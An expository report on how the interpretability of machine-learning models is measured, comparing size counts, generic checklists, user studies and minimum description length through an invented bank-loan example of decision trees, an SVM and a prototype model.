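# Testing how interpretable a machine-learning model is: heuristic, generic and user-specific measures

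## What an interpretability test measures, and the three kinds of test

A machine-learning model is a procedure that a computer works out from past cases and applies to new ones. A bank might use one to predict, from a few facts about an applicant, whether that person will repay a loan. Some models fit on half a page, and a clerk can follow them line by line. Others consist of millions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why one applicant passed and another failed. Interpretability is how well a person can understand a model in a reasonable time, given the form in which it is shown to them. An interpretability test tries to measure this, to show which of two models is easier to understand and perhaps by how much.

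The reasons for measuring interpretability are mostly practical. Bibal and Frénay's short 2016 survey, *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*, gives several. Doctors want to follow the reasoning behind a diagnosis before they accept it, especially when it surprises them. Experts can find an anomaly in a model only if they can understand the model. In some countries, the law requires banks to give clear reasons when they deny credit. And when two models are about equally accurate, choosing between them requires another criterion. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, add that people subject to algorithmic decisions, in criminal justice for example, arguably have a moral right to understand how those decisions were made. The Gradient's *Interpretability in Machine Learning* points out that people who want to appeal a decision have nothing specific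 to contest if it can't be broken down into parts.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace most of these needs to incompleteness, meaning that the people who built the system could not write down everything they wanted from it. Their example is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol levels without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. That gap does not show up in any accuracy figure, but a doctor who can read the model may notice it. Where there is no such gap, interpretability may be unnecessary. Nobody needs an explanation from a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because its mistakes do little harm or because long use has already shown that it works.

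Interpretability is hard to define because it depends on the reader as well as the model. The number of nodes in a decision tree is a property of the tree, but whether readers understand the tree also depends on what they know and how long they have. Doshi-Velez and Kim define a system as interpretable to the extent that it can be explained, or shown in terms that make sense, to a human being. That person may be a nurse at a bedside with a minute to spare or a scientist with a week. Rüping's 2006 doctoral thesis, on which Bibal and Frénay draw, made time part of the concept because, without a time limit, one could argue that anybody can eventually understand any model.

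Definitions of interpretability have multiplied. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers gave diverse and sometimes non-overlapping motives for interpretability, and many notions of what produces it. Fürnkranz (2024), who works on rule learning, still calls it an ill-defined concept with only a few formal definitions. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that much of the field's evaluation relies on "you'll know it when you see it". They find this reasonable, since human beings are the right judges. But intuition can't settle the questions a test has to answer, such as how to compare a model that uses few features with one that stores few examples.

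We also can't tell how interpretable a model is from its type or size. The Gradient's essay gives two examples. No one could understand a decision tree with a billion nodes, even though decision trees are generally considered readable. The nearest-neighbour method keeps its whole training set, possibly billions of points, but can be described in one sentence: give the new case the label of the stored cases closest to it.

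### What interpretability is not

Bibal and Frénay treat "understandability" and "comprehensibility" as strict synonyms of interpretability. "Mental fit", an older term, is close in meaning and contrasts with "data fit", which is accuracy. The meaning of "explainability" is less settled. Bibal (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, reserves it for models that people cannot understand directly and that must be explained by other means. Understanding a model is also different from understanding the algorithm that produced it. Someone can know exactly how an algorithm grows decision trees and still not understand a tree it grew.

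Rüping counted accuracy as part of interpretability because one can always write a trivial rule that everyone understands and that has nothing to do with the data. The worry is fair, but combining the two in one score makes a bad measurement, because when the score rises, nobody knows whether the model became clearer or better at predicting. It is safer to report accuracy next to interpretability and to distrust either figure without the other. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, list predictive accuracy separately from descriptive accuracy (how faithfully an interpretation describes what the model learned) and from relevancy, which they judge relative to a human audience.

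Acceptability is also different from interpretability. The standard example comes from Freitas, a computer scientist whose 2014 position paper Bibal and Frénay discuss. Anybody can understand a decision tree with three nodes (one question and two possible answers), but a medical expert may refuse to use it because it looks far too simple for the illness in question. Bibal and Frénay conclude that an acceptable model must be interpretable, but an interpretable model need not be acceptable. The second claim is right, but the first seems too strong, because people do accept systems they cannot follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention aircraft collision avoidance, which people trust because it has been studied and used.

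Asking experts whether they would use a model does not measure whether they understand it, and neither does measuring trust. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that an explanation can raise trust merely by making the output appear justified.

Justifiability is a model's agreement with what domain experts already know. A rule that favours loan applicants because they have large debts would be easy to understand but very hard to justify. An expert has to understand the rule before objecting to it, so a model that fails on justifiability in this way is fairly interpretable.

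### Four types of model and an invented loan example

Suppose a bank has records of 400 past borrowers, of whom 240 repaid their loans and 160 did not. All figures in the loan example are invented. For each borrower, the bank knows the answers to four yes-or-no questions, which are the model's features: whether the person had a steady income, large debts, five years in the same job, and a phone contract. Someone who always guessed the more common outcome, "will repay", would be wrong 160 times, so a useful model must make fewer mistakes than that.

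A *decision tree* is a branching series of questions. The clerk starts at the top node and follows the branch that matches each of the applicant's answers until reaching a leaf, a node that gives a forecast instead of another question. For example, an applicant with a steady income and no large debts might reach a leaf that forecasts repayment. Only the path followed matters for any one applicant, as *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes, while the complexity of the whole tree depends on its depth and its number of nodes and leaves. The bank's small tree has 7 nodes (three questions and four leaves) and makes 64 errors. Its large tree has 15 nodes (seven questions and eight leaves) and makes 56 errors.

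A *rule list* is a series of "if … then …" statements that the clerk reads from the top, stopping at the first one that fits. Each leaf of a tree becomes one rule, so the small tree converts into four rules and the large one into eight. The order of these rules doesn't matter because exactly one fits each applicant. In rule lists generally, two rules may fit the same person, in which case the earlier one applies.

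A *support vector machine* (SVM) is a different sort of object. It retains some of the training cases, the support vectors, and compares each new applicant with all of them. The bank's SVM has 130, and its forecast depends on the sign of a sum:

f(x) = α₁y₁K(x₁, x) + α₂y₂K(x₂, x) + … + α₁₃₀y₁₃₀K(x₁₃₀, x) + b

Here x is the new applicant and x₁ to x₁₃₀ are the support vectors. Each y is +1 for a borrower who repaid and −1 for one who did not, each α is a weight learned in training, and b is a constant. K, the kernel, is a formula for how similar two applicants are. If the sum is positive, the model predicts that the applicant will repay; the decision boundary is where the sum equals zero. With a linear kernel, the simplest kind, the sum reduces to one weight per feature, but the bank's kernel is not linear. This model makes 48 errors, the fewest of the four.

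A *prototype model* stores a few typical examples and gives each applicant the class of the nearest one. The bank's model has two prototypes, a typical good borrower and a typical bad one, and four feature weights. The distance from an applicant to a prototype is the sum of the weights of the features on which they differ. The model makes 60 errors.

| Model (invented figures) | Size | Errors in 400 cases | Error rate |
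|---|---|---|---|
| Always "will repay" | – | 160 | 40% |
| Small tree | 7 nodes | 64 | 16% |
| Large tree | 15 nodes | 56 | 14% |
| SVM | 130 support vectors | 48 | 12% |
| Prototype model | 2 prototypes, 4 feature weights | 60 | 15% |

These are errors on the training cases, so they make every model look more accurate than it is, usually the bigger ones most. A real bank would count errors on loans it had kept out of the training data.

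The four yes-or-no features in the example allow only 2⁴ = 16 different applicants, so the bank could print any of these models, including the SVM, as a table of 16 rows with a forecast beside each. A loan officer could then look up the SVM's forecasts as easily as the tree's. With forty features, the table would need about a trillion rows, too many to use this way. Bibal and Frénay end their survey with a related remark that one could argue people only ever compare the interpretability of representations, the forms in which they see models, and never that of the models themselves.

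### Heuristic, generic and specific tests

In a *heuristic test*, the tester computes a number from the model alone, such as its count of nodes or rules, and uses it as a proxy for human understanding. The tester can use this number to rank models of the same type, such as two trees with 7 and 15 nodes, but not to rank a tree against an SVM, which has no nodes. *ML Interpretability* (2022) defends this restriction on philosophical grounds, arguing that interpretability is heterogeneous but that a given degree of it has a reasonably clear meaning within a given class of models.

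Some researchers have proposed counts that can compare different types of model. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes "decision complexity", the minimum number of parameters that a classifier needs to make one prediction. This is the number of nodes for a tree, the number of connections for a neural network, and the size of the training set for the nearest-neighbour method. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) instead counts the operations needed to run a model on one input. Both measures provide a common scale, but they assume that a unit takes a reader the same effort wherever it occurs. On the bank's data, the small tree would have a decision complexity of 7 and a nearest-neighbour model would have one of 400, though only the nearest-neighbour model can be described in a single sentence. Calculations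 on the model can't show whether the assumption holds, because it is about people.

A *generic test* is a set of yes-or-no questions that can be asked of any type of model, such as whether it selects features. The set discussed most here comes from Backhaus and Seiffert. A generic test can rank a tree against an SVM, but it gives all models of the same type the same marks, whatever their size, so it cannot distinguish the bank's small tree from its large one. This matters if a very simple SVM can be more interpretable than a very complex tree, as Bibal and Frénay (2016) suggest in *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*.

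For a *specific test*, the tester recruits a given group of users and measures how they understand or use a model on a given task. In forward prediction, for example, users see the model and an applicant's details and predict the model's answer. Slack and colleagues call the ability to do this simulatability. Such a test can compare any models that people can look at, whether of one type or several, but it does not justify comparisons for other users, other tasks or other ways of drawing the same model. Bibal and Frénay add that the user-based approach cannot quantify interpretability. That is truer of opinion surveys than of tasks with right answers, where the share of correct answers is a usable number. The practical difficulty is that a training algorithm cannot compute that share for itself, whereas it can keep a node count low during training.

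Bibal and Frénay divide measures into a heuristic approach, which compares models as mathematical objects, and a user-based approach, which asks people to judge models through their representations. They discuss Backhaus and Seiffert's generic criteria within the heuristic approach, as a way around the problem of comparing node counts across model types. Treating these criteria as a third kind only rearranges the same material, but it separates size counts, which work only within a type, from generic questions, which work only between types.

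Other writers use "specific" to refer to the model, not the users. Bibal and Frénay adapt a 2007 taxonomy by Lavesson and Davidsson, which sorts evaluation methods by whether they assess a learning algorithm, a configuration of that algorithm, or a finished model. Within each group, a method is specific if it works for only one type, and general otherwise. A node count is specific in this sense, though this report classes it as heuristic. The word has the same meaning in the now common contrast between "model-specific" and "model-agnostic" methods, as in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021). *Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (2022) likewise classes the sparsity of a linear model, which is a size count, as model-specific.

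The best-known division of the field is a different one again. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how much of the real situation they keep:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real experts on the real task, or on a part of it. Loan officers would decide actual applications with the model in front of them, and the tester would see whether they caught more of its mistakes.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it. Forward prediction belongs here. So does showing people two explanations and asking which is better.
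- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks some formal property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation and measures that.

Speith and Langer match this classification to Bibal and Frénay's two categories: application-grounded and human-grounded methods are user-based, and functionally-grounded ones are heuristic. Specific tests therefore cover the two classes that involve people, while heuristic and generic tests both fall under the functionally-grounded class. Generic tests fit that class a little loosely, since a checklist of yes-or-no questions is hardly a formal definition of interpretability, but they belong there because they involve no participants. Speith and Langer describe application-grounded studies as slow and expensive but informative about real effects on real experts, and human-grounded ones as cheaper but of little help for specialised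 settings. A result from online volunteers who predict a model's output is evidence about loan officers only to the extent that the two groups interpret the model in the same way.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that functionally-grounded evaluation is most appropriate once someone has validated the type of model or the proxy in experiments with people. A researcher who reports that a new method yields smaller trees relies on someone else's evidence that smaller trees are easier to understand. In 2016 Bibal and Frénay looked for such evidence and reported that the question of whether heuristics accurately model users' understanding had "almost no answer".

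## Heuristic tests: counting rules, nodes and conditions

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found no experiments in the work they reviewed on how long people need to understand an explanation. Some of the papers instead used size to approximate complexity, measuring the depth of a tree, the number of rules, or the number of conditions joined by "and".

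### How to count

To run a heuristic test, the tester chooses a unit to count, such as rules, nodes or conditions, and a fixed representation of the model. The tester then counts the units and compares the total only with totals for other models of the same type. The counting is easy, and nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the unit and the representation.

The tester has to define the unit because authors use the same words differently. In *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, "rule size" means the number of cases a rule covers, so researchers usually want it to be large. Someone who uses it to mean the number of conditions wants it to be small. The tester also has to decide how to count ranges. *EDST*, a study that predicts which drugs work better in combination, includes a rule that requires one feature to be above 0.59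 and no higher than 0.66. This is one condition if a range counts as a single test, and two if each comparison counts. Either convention works if the tester applies it to both models.

For trees, the usual counts are the nodes, the leaves and the depth, which is the number of questions on the longest path from the top to a leaf. For rules, they are the number of rules and the rule length, which is the number of conditions in the "if" part. For a linear model, which adds up weighted features, testers count the non-zero weights, since a feature with a weight of zero has no effect. *ML Interpretability* argues that linear models become harder to grasp as the number of inputs grows. It mentions LASSO as a remedy, a training method that sets many weights to exactly zero.

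Some of these counts carry the same information. A tree of yes-or-no questions always has one more leaf than it has questions, and each leaf ends exactly one path, as *Greedy Algorithm for Deriving Decision Rules from Decision Tree Ensembles* notes. A tree with four leaves therefore has three questions and seven nodes, so reporting all three numbers gives no more information than reporting one. Depth adds information, because three questions can form either a chain or a balanced tree.

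Both of the bank's invented trees are complete, meaning that all paths within a tree have the same length, counted in questions. Each of the small tree's 4 rules therefore has length 2, and each of the large tree's 8 rules has length 3.

| Count (invented trees) | Small tree | Large tree | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Leaves, or rules | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Nodes | 7 | 15 | 2.1 |
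| Conditions in all the rules | 8 | 24 | 3 |

The small tree is simpler in every row, but how much simpler varies from row to row. A tester can therefore defend the ranking, but a claim that one tree is "three times as complex" as the other depends on the unit being counted.

### The interpretability index

The last row of the table is a measure with a name. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, define the interpretability index of a model as the sum of the lengths of all its rules:

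Int = length(rule 1) + length(rule 2) + … + length(last rule)

The small tree has Int = 4 × 2 = 8, and the large tree has Int = 8 × 3 = 24. A lower index means a simpler model. The index rises with every extra rule and every extra condition. Its inventors call it reasonable even if it "seems naive".

To get a figure between 0 and 1, they divide the lowest index in the comparison by the index of the model in question. This simplicity score is 8/8 = 1 for the small tree and 8/24 = 0.33 for the large one. It depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose the bank adds a tree with a single question, which gives two rules of length 1 and an index of 2. The small tree's score drops to 0.25 and the large tree's to 0.08, although neither tree has changed. Margot and Luta recognise this, and say that scoring a single algorithm would require a threshold, perhaps from a survey of how large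 a rule set people are willing to use. (Simplicity is also one of three parts of a broader score they propose, along with accuracy and stability.)

They tried the measure on several rule-learning algorithms. On a dataset for predicting ozone levels from daily weather, the average simplicity score was 0.96 for the Covering Algorithm, whose designers wanted very simple models, and 0.01 for RuleFit, which combines many rules in a weighted sum. RuleFit's models therefore had roughly a hundred times as many conditions. They were also the most accurate, scoring 0.74 against 0.56 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average. But the experimenters allowed RuleFit up to 2,000 rules and limited another algorithm, SIRUS, to 10, so the simplicity scores partly reflect the chosen settings rather than the algorithms themselves.

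### The same answers with a different count

Suppose that two of the small tree's leaves forecast repayment and two do not, so that it converts into these four invented rules:

1. If the applicant has a steady income and no large debts, then "will repay".
2. If the applicant has a steady income and large debts, then "will not repay".
3. If the applicant has no steady income but five years in the same job, then "will repay".
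4. If the applicant has no steady income and less than five years in the same job, then "will not repay".

The bank can replace rules 2 and 4 with a final default, "otherwise, will not repay", without changing any applicant's answer. The default has no conditions, so the index falls from 8 to 4.

The clerk has probably gained less than the index suggests. The tree requires two checks for every applicant, but with the shortened list the clerk can refuse someone only after finding that neither remaining rule applies, which takes three checks (counting a second look at the applicant's income). The list also no longer states a reason for any refusal, so the clerk could tell a refused applicant only that no rule for approval applied.

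Rewriting can change the index by much more than half. Suppose a tree's seven questions form a chain, so that one answer to each question leads to a leaf and the other leads to the next question, if there is one. Such a tree would need more features than the bank has. If we write it as eight separate rules, each rule has to repeat the questions above it, and the index is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7 = 35. If we write it as an ordered list, in which each rule applies only when the earlier ones have failed, it needs seven one-condition rules and a default, and the index is 7.

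For some formats, it is unclear what value the index should take. Guidotti and colleagues describe "m-of-n" rules, which apply when at least m of n conditions are true. "At least two of these four" contains four conditions, but writing it as ordinary rules takes six rules of length 2, with an index of 12. Most people would surely prefer the short version. A tester who scores two models in different formats, because that is how their software prints them, is mostly comparing the formats.

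Ordered lists also differ from unordered sets in a way that length does not capture. *No silver bullet* describes the problem of overlap in unordered sets, where two rules that predict different classes may both fit the same case, so the set gives no single answer. For example, the rules "if steady income, will repay" and "if large debts, will not repay" have an index of only 2, but they contradict each other for anyone with both a steady income and large debts, which is 4 of the 16 possible applicants. If none of the bank's 400 past borrowers had both, a tester who checked only their records would find no overlap. *No silver bullet* points out that an earlier definition of overlap was limited to recorded cases in this way.

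Overlap between rules causes practical problems in medicine. *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups* uses rules to estimate a patient's risk of returning to intensive care. When only one rule covers a patient, the estimate is the readmission rate among all patients the rule covers. When several rules cover a patient, each may give a different risk, and the traditional ways of reconciling them make each rule harder to interpret. Anyone who shortens an unordered set of rules should therefore report the overlap as well as the index.

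### Adding up conditions

Margot and Luta also point out that one hundred rules of length 1 have the same index as one rule of length 100, which they admit is debatable.

The tie is exactly right in one special case. Suppose one model has a single rule that approves anyone who meets a hundred conditions, and a default that refuses everyone else. Another has a hundred rules, each refusing anyone who fails one of those conditions, and a default that approves everyone else. The two models are equivalent, and a reader would use either as a checklist. But if some of the hundred short rules approve and others refuse, the reader has to keep track of their order or resolve their contradictions. That is much harder than working down a checklist, yet the index is still 100.

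The sum also includes conditions that nobody has to check for a given case. The large tree has 24 conditions when written as rules, but any one applicant requires only 3 checks. Many of the 24 are repeats, since the tree contains only seven questions and the top one appears in all eight rules.

Which number matters depends on what the reader is trying to understand. Guidotti and colleagues distinguish local interpretability, which means understanding the reasons for a single decision, from global interpretability, which means following the logic of the whole model. A clerk who has to explain one refusal needs local interpretability, so depth is the better count, and by that count the large tree takes only 50% more work than the small one. An auditor who wants to know the bank's entire policy has to read all the rules, so their total number is more relevant.

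### Trees against support vectors

None of these counts can rank a tree against a support vector machine (SVM). The ratio of the SVM's 130 support vectors to the small tree's 7 nodes is meaningless, because support vectors and nodes are different kinds of unit. Node counts can't be compared between trees and neural networks either, because a neural network's "nodes" are units that do arithmetic on numbers from other units. Bibal and Frénay give this as their example of an impossible comparison.

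Turning both models into rules would not be enough to get around this. The SVM's 16-row table would count as 16 rules of length 4, with an index of 64, but so would the small tree written as a full table. To tell them apart, somebody would have to compress each table into the fewest possible conditions, and the result would depend on their skill at compressing as well as on the models. Margot and Luta restrict their index to rules and trees for now, which seems wise.

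### What a count leaves out

If the bank replaced "steady income" with "phone contract" throughout the small tree, the tree would still have 7 nodes, a depth of 2 and an index of 8, but a loan officer would struggle to see why a phone contract should come first. Bibal and Frénay report Freitas's objection that heuristics deal with "syntactical interpretability", the form of the model, and leave out what it means.

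The *EDST* rule with the range from 0.59 to 0.66 has only two conditions, but they concern "feature 1695" and "feature 431". A pharmacologist without a key to those numbers could apply the rule correctly and learn nothing about drugs from it. A count also gives every condition the same weight, although some take more work to check than others. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations* notes that a patient's gender is easy to establish, while other health measurements can require an expensive investigation.

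Someone could exploit this gap to get a good interpretability score. Suppose the bank computes the SVM's sum for each applicant and stores it as a fifth feature, called "score". A tree with the single question "is the score positive?" has 3 nodes and an index of 2. It makes only 48 errors, because its decisions are the same as the SVM's. It beats both of the bank's trees on size and accuracy together, but it is no easier to understand than the SVM. Real cases are usually less blatant, but *ML Interpretability* cites a related warning from Lipton that linear models may need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of complex ones, and that such features can compromise interpretability.

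Margot and Luta suggest that a later version of their measure could include meaning, by using language-processing software to estimate from a body of text how closely a rule's features relate to what the rule predicts. This might catch "phone contract", but it would mostly measure whether the rule agrees with what people already write about loans, which is closer to justifiability than to interpretability.

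### Seven plus or minus two

Judging whether a model is too large requires a limit as well as a count. Some authors take this limit from psychology, citing George Miller's work for the claim that people can deal with only 7 ± 2 abstract entities at a time. Bibal and Frénay mention that Weihs and Sondhauss proposed allowing at most seven dimensions for this reason.

Much of *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews experiments on absolute judgment, in which people identify a stimulus with nothing to compare it to. In one experiment, listeners heard a tone and had to give its number in a set. They never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, and made frequent mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenter used, listeners could sort them reliably into only about six classes. The limit was about five classes for loudness and about four for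 saltiness. Across all the stimuli, it averaged about 6.5 classes and ranged from 3 to 15.

Miller stressed that this limit applied only to stimuli that vary in one respect. In the laboratory, people could tell apart about 24 positions of a dot in a square, which vary in two dimensions, compared with 10 to 15 along a line. People can recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of words, which differ in many ways at once, and conditions in a rule are much more like words than like tones.

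The article covers a second limit, on immediate memory, which is the number of items people can repeat right after hearing them. Miller withheld judgment on why seven appeared in both limits, but said he suspected "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

Miller later rejected using his number seven as a rule for documents. In 1998 Mark Halpern, who edited technical manuals, wrote to him because a director had banned lists of more than seven or perhaps nine items. In his reply, published in *The magical number seven, plus or minus two* (Tufte, 2003), Miller wrote that seven was a limit on telling one-dimensional stimuli apart and on immediate recall, and that neither had anything to do with how well people comprehend printed text. A decision tree on paper is also printed text, and the clerk can look at it again as often as necessary.

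The cap is easier to justify when people have to remember the model, such as a nurse who applies a rule at the bedside without looking it up. Even then, immediate recall isn't quite the right comparison, since the nurse can learn the rule over weeks. The limit on recall also applies to chunks, which vary in size, and Miller pointed out that people can remember more by grouping items. An experienced loan officer may remember "steady income and no large debts" as one idea, "sound finances", where a trainee has to remember two. If so, the number of chunks depends on the reader, and nobody can compute it from the model alone. The number seven is also disputed. The notes to *Universal Principles of Design*, a handbook by Lidwell, Holden and Butler, cite a 2001 reconsideration by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, whose title replaces seven with four.

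Even someone who accepted the cap would not know what to count. The bank's large tree has 7 questions and 8 rules, which is within 7 ± 2, but it also has 15 nodes and 24 conditions, which is far outside that range. I don't think Miller's article can justify any cap on model size. Other limits are not automatically better supported. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, give "decision trees of depth 3" as an example of a class of interpretable models, and both of the bank's trees would qualify. This is fine as an illustration, but it is not evidence that people can no longer follow a tree at depth 4.

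### Why researchers still count

Counting is faster than testing with people, since a computer can count the nodes of a million trees in the time it takes to recruit one volunteer. Two testers who agree on the unit and the format will also get the same number, whereas two groups of volunteers may get different results.

The most important advantage of heuristics, which Bibal and Frénay mention, is still that an algorithm can keep a count low during training, as one goal among several. Standard tree-growing methods already do this by growing a large tree and then cutting it back to a chosen balance between size and accuracy. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, describe a more elaborate method, MUSE, which imitates an unreadable model with nested if–then rules and uses seven measures of interpretability. Four of them, including the number of conditions and the overlap between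 rules, count towards the score that the algorithm is designed to maximise, along with how faithfully the rules imitate the model. The user must set caps on the other three, including the size of the rule set.

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) still relies on such counts for trees. *EDST* goes further. It reports that its trees have about half the depth and half the leaves of traditional ones, on average over five splits of the data, and concludes that they "have better interpretability". The comparison shows convincingly that the trees are smaller, but it didn't test whether people understand them better. The conclusion may well be true, since both sets of trees have the same form and the difference in size is large.

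An algorithm that optimises a count also needs a rule for how much accuracy to give up for a smaller count. Suppose the bank adds a penalty of p errors for each leaf. The small tree then scores 64 + 4p and the large one 56 + 8p, where lower is better, so the small tree is preferred whenever p is more than 2. If the penalty applies to each condition instead, the small tree is preferred whenever the penalty is more than half an error. The counts don't determine the right penalty, so the bank would have to choose it, unless it measured size and errors in the same unit, as description length does with bits.

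## Heuristic tests: minimum description length

The minimum description length principle (MDL) offers a way to set the penalty that the bank had to choose for itself. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, started from the fact that the number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the model one assumes to have produced them. He proposed choosing the model that makes the description shortest, which means minimising

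L(model) + L(data given the model)

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model. The second is the number needed to write down the data for someone who already has the model, which for a classifier means correcting its errors. This is called a two-part code. Newer versions of MDL exist, but Grünwald and Roos (2019) say in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that the two-part code is still important in practice.

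Minimum description length is more attractive than a node count because nobody seems to have to decide how many errors a leaf is worth. An extra question in a tree is worthwhile if it saves more bits in corrections than it takes to write down. Rissanen hoped that this would determine the best size for a decision tree without "fudge factors".

### How to score a tree

Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explain the method as a communication problem. In the bank's case, a sender and a receiver both have the table of 400 borrowers, but the receiver's copy lacks the column showing who repaid. The sender could transmit that column directly, at one bit per borrower, or transmit a tree and a list of the borrowers it gets wrong. The best tree is the one that makes the tree and list together shortest.

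Before scoring anything, the two have to agree on a code. Here is a simple one, code A. The sender goes through the tree from the top, always taking the "yes" branch first. For a question, the sender writes 1 and then two bits that name the feature: 00 for steady income, 01 for large debts, 10 for five years in the same job and 11 for a phone contract. For a leaf, the sender writes 0 and then one bit for the class, 1 for "will repay" and 0 for "will not repay". The bank's small tree becomes

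1 00 · 1 01 · 0 0 · 0 1 · 1 10 · 0 1 · 0 0

That is 17 bits (the dots are only for readability). The large tree has seven questions at 3 bits each and eight leaves at 2 bits each, so it takes 37 bits.

Next come the errors. In an ideal code, an event with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so rare events are expensive and common ones cheap. The small tree is wrong about 16% of the borrowers. Marking a borrower as an error therefore costs 2.64 bits, and marking one as correct costs 0.25. For 64 errors and 336 correct forecasts, this comes to 253.7 bits. In general, the cost for an error rate e is 400 × H(e), where H is the binary entropy:

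H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

For the large tree's error rate of 14%, the cost is 233.7 bits. (An exact code, which also has to state the number of errors, takes about 3.5 bits more for either tree, so it doesn't affect the comparison.)

The small tree's total is 17 + 253.7 = 270.7 bits. Always guessing "will repay" is equivalent to a tree with a single leaf, which takes 2 bits to write down and 388.4 to correct. The small tree saves about 120 bits by comparison, which is good evidence that it has found a real pattern.

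Quinlan and Rivest also give an example in which the method rejects a tree. The data are 14 Saturday mornings, each labelled as suitable or unsuitable for some activity. A tree with five leaves classifies all 14 correctly, but it takes 18.2 bits to encode, plus 5.6 bits to record that no leaf has any exceptions. Listing the 14 labels without a tree would take only 14 bits. They conclude that so few cases don't justify any tree larger than a single leaf. Counting errors alone would have favoured the five-leaf tree, and counting nodes alone could not have shown whether its accuracy justified its size.

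### Three codes for the same two trees

Other codes are just as easy to defend as code A. Code B uses the fact that nobody needs to ask an applicant the same question twice. After the first question on a path, three features remain, so naming one takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. After the second, two remain, so naming one takes 1 bit. This is Quinlan and Rivest's own code for trees with yes-or-no features. Compared with code A, it saves 0.8 bits on the small tree and 4.8 on the large one.

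Code C is code A with 3 extra bits per question to specify a threshold. Questions about numerical features, such as age or income, need a threshold (as in "is the applicant under 40?"), and 3 bits are enough to choose among eight. In their experiments, Quinlan and Rivest used log₂ n bits to choose among n known values, which would be 8.6 bits for a feature with 400 different values.

| Code (invented figures) | Small tree: model + errors | Large tree: model + errors | Shorter description |
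|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 + 253.7 = 270.7 | 37 + 233.7 = 270.7 | Tie |
| B | 16.2 + 253.7 = 269.9 | 32.2 + 233.7 = 265.9 | Large tree, by 4 bits |
| C | 26 + 253.7 = 279.7 | 58 + 233.7 = 291.7 | Small tree, by 12 bits |

The trees and their errors are the same in every row, so the choice of code alone determines which tree has the shorter description.

Choosing a code is, in effect, choosing the bank's penalty per leaf, but less visibly. The large tree makes 8 fewer errors and saves 20 bits in corrections, so each error takes 2.5 bits to correct. Each extra leaf adds one question, and together they take 5 bits under code A, 4 under code B and 8 under code C. These are equivalent to penalties of 2, 1.6 and 3.2 errors per leaf.

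If we ignore the errors, L(model) is about half as long for the small tree as for the large one under all three codes. That ranking is reliable, but we already had it from the node count.

Quinlan and Rivest found that bits used to encode the tree and bits used to encode its errors might not deserve equal weight. When they doubled the weight on the error bits for a dataset called Endgame, the resulting tree grew in size from 15 to 35, and its error rate on new cases fell from 17.9% to 11.5%. They suspected that their tree code was inefficient, which would make the descriptions of large trees too long, but they had little theory to justify any weight other than one.

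### Why the invariance theorem does not help

*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) states a theorem that seems to imply that the choice of code hardly matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print the same data differ by at most a constant, however long the data are. This holds because a program in one language also runs in the other if we put a translator in front of it, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the data.

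This constant is negligible for a description of a billion bits, but not for the bank's trees. At 8 bits per character, even an implausibly short translator of 100 characters takes 800 bits, about three times the length of the small tree's whole description. Differences of only 4 and 12 bits decided between the trees. Grünwald accepts that for small samples the theorem "does not say much", and that the result may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax.

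The theorem doesn't strictly apply to codes A, B and C, because they can describe only trees and so are not general-purpose languages. The difference between codes A and C grows by 3 bits with every question, so no constant limits it.

More data would make the choice of code matter less. With 4,000 borrowers and the same error rates, the large tree would save 200 bits in corrections and have the shorter description under all three codes. With 40 borrowers, it would save only 2 bits, and the small tree's description would be shorter under all three. Grünwald treats it as normal that MDL may select more complex models as data accumulate. This is sensible for predicting repayments but strange for testing interpretability, because the large tree is no easier to read when the bank has more records.

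### Can a better code settle it?

Grünwald warns that a model's description can be very long under one code and short under another, so the procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". Defenders of MDL have several replies.

One way to choose a code is to use the most efficient one available. Quinlan and Rivest insist on efficiency because an inefficient code for trees leads to trees that are too small, while an inefficient code for errors leads to trees that are too large. By this standard, the bank should drop code C, because yes-or-no features need no thresholds, and prefer code B to code A, because B's descriptions are never longer than A's. The large tree would then have the shorter total description, by 4 bits.

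But the errors must be encoded too, and Quinlan and Rivest list them leaf by leaf. Suppose each leaf of the small tree covers 100 borrowers with 16 errors, and each leaf of the large tree covers 50 borrowers with 7 errors. Their method then takes 263.6 bits to encode the small tree's errors and 250.2 bits to encode the large tree's, and the small tree's total description is about 3 bits shorter, even under code B. A single list of all the errors would take fewer bits here, but separate lists could take fewer if the errors were concentrated in a few leaves. The bank can't know which code is more efficient until it has seen where the errors fall.

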